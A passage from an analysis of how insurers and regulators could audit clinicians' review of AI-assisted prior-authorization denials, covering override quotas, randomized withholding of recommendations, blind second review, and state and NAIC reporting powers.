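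If managers set a quota for overrides, reviewers may have to reject correct recommendations to meet it. Suppose an insurer tells its reviewers to reject 5% of recommended denials, but only 1% are wrong. Out of every 1,000, reviewers must reject 50, and at least 40 of those denials will be correct. A quota that covers every kind of recommendation is more dangerous, because a reviewer could meet it by denying care that the assistant recommended approving. An override quota would be no more closely connected to what the patient needs than UnitedHealth's alleged 1% target, which rewarded staff for agreeing with a prediction. It might also be illegal in Nebraska, which bars insurers from rewarding or penalizing reviewers for the number of denials they issue.

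### Withholding the recommendation at random

The court records do not show what UnitedHealth's medical directors would have decided without nH Predict. An insurer could answer that kind of question by randomly choosing, for each file, whether the reviewer sees the assistant's recommendation. The assistant makes a recommendation for every file, and the system stores the hidden ones for comparison.

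Suppose the assistant recommends denial in 2,000 files, and the system hides the recommendation from reviewers in 200 of them, chosen at random. Reviewers deny 96% of the requests when they see the recommendation and 80% when they don't. The difference is 16 percentage points, with a margin of error of about six. Because the selection was random, seeing the recommendation probably caused the difference.

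This method measures the assistant's influence without anyone having to know the right answers. To find out whether that influence is good or bad, independent clinicians would have to judge a sample of files from both groups. A difference of zero is also ambiguous, because it would result if reviewers judged every case for themselves or if they denied every file the software did not approve.

If the assistant lists evidence but gives no verdict, the insurer can withhold the list instead. Patients in that group would get a review without AI, which is what Mello and colleagues want for every complex case. These patients would be worse off only if the assistant usually helps, or if the reviewer doesn't get the extra time she needs to read the file.

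An insurer could distort the comparison by sending one group easier files, giving that group's reviewers more time, or leaving the hidden recommendation visible on another screen. The auditor should control the random draw and check that the two groups had similar patients, deadlines and staffing.

### Blind second review

For a blind second review, the auditor gives clinicians in the relevant specialty a random sample of denials, mixed with some approvals so that they can't assume every claim was denied. The clinicians read the record without seeing the AI's output or the original decision.

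This method measures whether the final decision was right, which is what matters most to patients. The inspector general's review of 250 denials shows that it is practical on a modest scale. To find out whether the original reviewer was at fault, the clinicians should judge each case twice, first with the file she had and then with the full medical record. If they change their minds only after seeing pages that the facility never sent, the problem was an incomplete request, though the insurer may still have been wrong not to ask for those pages.

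Clinicians normally disagree on some files, so two of them should independently judge part of the sample. If they disagree with each other on 10% of files, a 12% rate of disagreement with the insurer is weak evidence of poor review. A 30% rate would be hard to attribute to normal disagreement.

If the sample includes both accepted and rejected recommendations, the auditor can estimate what share of the mistakes reviewers caught. A second review would find mistakes in about 3% of the 980 recommendations the careful team accepted, or roughly 30, and in all 20 that the team rejected. The team therefore caught 20 of about 50 mistakes.

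The insurer can weaken the check by choosing the files or by employing the second reviewers. A less obvious way is to give those reviewers the assistant's summary to save time. If the summary leaves out page 31, both clinicians will miss it, and their agreement will seem to confirm the first clinician's decision.

### Comparing reviewers and reading their reasons

If software assigns files at random among reviewers in the same specialty, they should all get a similar mix of patients. If one reviewer then denies 90% of requests and another denies 60%, the outcome depends partly on which reviewer got the file. The comparison doesn't show which of them is right. With 100 files each, a gap of about 11 points could be chance. A team where everybody signs everything may have no gap.

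An auditor can detect a rubber-stamping team more easily by comparing its busy days with its quiet ones. If reviewers accept 90% of recommendations on quiet days and 98% when the queue has doubled, they are probably checking less, since the assistant is unlikely to be more accurate on busy days. Reviewers can hide individual differences by keeping their acceptance rates close to the team's average, and supervisors can hide them by reassigning difficult files, so the auditor needs the original assignments.

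An auditor can also use software to compare each written reason with the assistant's text and with the same reviewer's earlier denials, and to flag long identical passages. The software should ignore quotations from the coverage criteria, which ought to match. If a reason includes an accurate detail that is in the record but not in the assistant's summary, that is good evidence that the reviewer opened the record.

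Language models have made this check much easier to defeat, because a reviewer can ask one to rephrase the assistant's reasons or find an obscure detail. Answers would be harder to fake by telephone. An auditor could call a reviewer the same afternoon and ask why she denied a particular request and what evidence would have changed her mind. Honest reviewers also forget cases, so one poor answer proves little, but a team that can rarely explain its denials has a problem.

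### What regulators can demand now

The current rules described here do not require insurers to report override rates or reading times, use seeded cases, withhold recommendations at random, or arrange blind second reviews. But regulators have the power to inspect records and ask questions.

Texas has the broadest power of inspection. Under the Texas Legislature's final law, the state's insurance commissioner may examine an insurer's use of an automated decision system for utilization review "at any time", and can therefore ask for logs, stored recommendations and written reasons. The definition includes systems that only "suggest, or recommend" a conclusion, so it covers an advisory assistant even if the reviewer makes every decision. It might not cover a tool that only summarizes the file. The Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis* notes that the bill does not expressly grant any new rulemaking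 authority, so a rule requiring every insurer to run seeded cases would need support from another law.

Maryland relies more on regular reporting. Alston & Bird's *New Maryland Law Regulates Use of AI in Health Care Utilization Management* (2025) explains that insurers must review an AI tool's performance, use and outcomes at least quarterly and let the commissioner audit the tool. Violations can bring fines, restitution or the loss of the insurer's license. A 2026 law also requires insurers to report each quarter how many adverse decisions they made, for which types of service, and whether they used AI. Silverboard and colleagues point out that the commissioner can investigate a significant rise in denials.

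According to the American Medical Association's *State Legislative Activity* (2025), insurers must report under Maryland's 2025 law whether they used AI "in making" an adverse decision. An industry group told lawmakers that "no carriers ever make an adverse decision with an artificial intelligence system" and that humans make all denials. An insurer that takes this view might report no use of AI even if its reviewers read an AI summary of every file.

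Washington's wording is better on this point. Insurers there must report the percentage of prior authorization denials that were "aided by AI", according to the National Law Review. The first reports were due by October 1, 2026, and also cover late decisions and average response times, according to PolicyRisk's *Washington SB 5395*. The commissioner will combine the reports and publish the results without naming insurers. The results will give a better picture of how widely insurers use AI for denials, but they won't show how long clinicians spent on them.

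California requires insurers to assess their tools periodically and revise them for accuracy and reliability, as KFF notes. This duty covers the tool and not the person using it. If an insurer measures accuracy by how often its reviewers agree with the tool, the score can rise as review gets worse, and a team that signs everything will score 100%. The same problem could affect the periodic reviews in Maryland and Washington, as well as Alabama's new annual certification that insurers monitor their AI for accuracy. Regulators should ask whose answers the insurer treated as correct when it measured accuracy.

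### The NAIC bulletin and its evaluation tool

By April 2026, at least 25 states had issued guidance based on the NAIC's 2023 model bulletin, according to KFF. The bulletin tells insurers that regulators may ask about any AI system's use, outcomes, validation, testing and audits. The American Medical Association stresses that such bulletins set expectations and are not enforceable as law. They rely on regulators' considerable existing powers to examine insurers.

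The NAIC has also been developing a standard set of questions, now called the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement. Twelve states began testing it in March 2026, and regulators planned to consider adopting it at their fall meeting. Hilton, in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*, reports heavy criticism from industry trade groups.

Under the August 2026 draft, insurers report how many AI systems they have, how they govern them, and details of high-risk models and the data behind them. For systems that directly affect consumers, insurers must discuss whether there is a human in the loop, whether volumes are high, how they find and fix errors, and whether they cut staff when they introduced the system. These are sensible questions, because an auditor should worry about high volume combined with a smaller staff, and an insurer that had never looked for errors could not easily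 explain how it finds them. But the draft has no question about what the human does, so an insurer could answer with a paragraph about its medical directors' qualifications.

Two definitions in the draft could also lead regulators to miss an assistant. The draft treats a model as having direct consumer impact if it automates a decision or "augments" one by suggesting an answer. It classifies a system that provides information without suggesting a decision as "support". An insurer could classify an AI summary of the chart as support, although a regulator could argue that the summary materially affects what happens to the patient. Insurers also set their own criteria for which models count as high-risk.

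The answers will be confidential to the extent that state law allows, so patients may never see them.

### What regulators could add without new laws

The simplest improvement would be to ask insurers better questions. NAIC says each state in the pilot can modify or add to the supplement, so a state could ask for the share of denials that reviewers signed in under a minute, separate override rates for recommended approvals and recommended denials, and the results of any blind second review. Insurers would have to disclose which of these they had never measured.

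| Regulator | Main power or duty today | What the regulator could probably add |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | Inspection at any time | Review of logs and reasons, and a blind second review of sampled files |
| Maryland | Quarterly reports, quarterly tool reviews and audits | The same, starting with insurers whose denials have risen |
| Washington | Annual reports, periodic tool reviews and audits of AI policies | A rule that says what a periodic review must include |
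| California | Periodic assessment of the tool | Questions about how the insurer measured accuracy |
| States with the NAIC bulletin | Questions about use, outcomes and testing | Questions about override rates and reading times |
| Medicare (CMS) | Audits of Medicare Advantage insurers | Blind second review of a random sample of denials |

Washington probably has the clearest legal route to requiring seeded cases. A section of Washington law requires insurers to review the "performance, use, and outcomes" of their AI, and the commissioner may adopt any rules necessary to implement that section. A tool's use arguably includes how reviewers respond to its wrong advice. Insurers might argue that a rule requiring seeded cases goes further than the law, and the commissioner would have a stronger case for requiring tests in general than for prescribing one design.

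CMS audits of Medicare Advantage already examine sample cases. But a file with the physician's signature and a valid criterion for the denial offers little evidence of how she reached her decision. Auditors could also request the assistant's output and the activity log, and have other clinicians judge the cases blind. If the WISeR pilot continues, CMS could go further there, since the pilot's contractors already accept audits as a condition of payment.

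Contracts may be the easiest way to require randomized withholding and seeded cases, because the buyer can specify both in advance. KFF notes that states can set performance and reporting requirements in their contracts with Medicaid insurers. State insurance laws usually don't apply to self-insured employer plans, but employers have a federal duty to monitor the companies that run those plans. An employer could ask its administrator for an annual test with 100 seeded denials and the resulting miss rate. Few employers face much legal pressure to do so, since workers have so far failed in lawsuits over this duty. Employers also pay the claims themselves, so they may not want to learn that their administrator denies too many.
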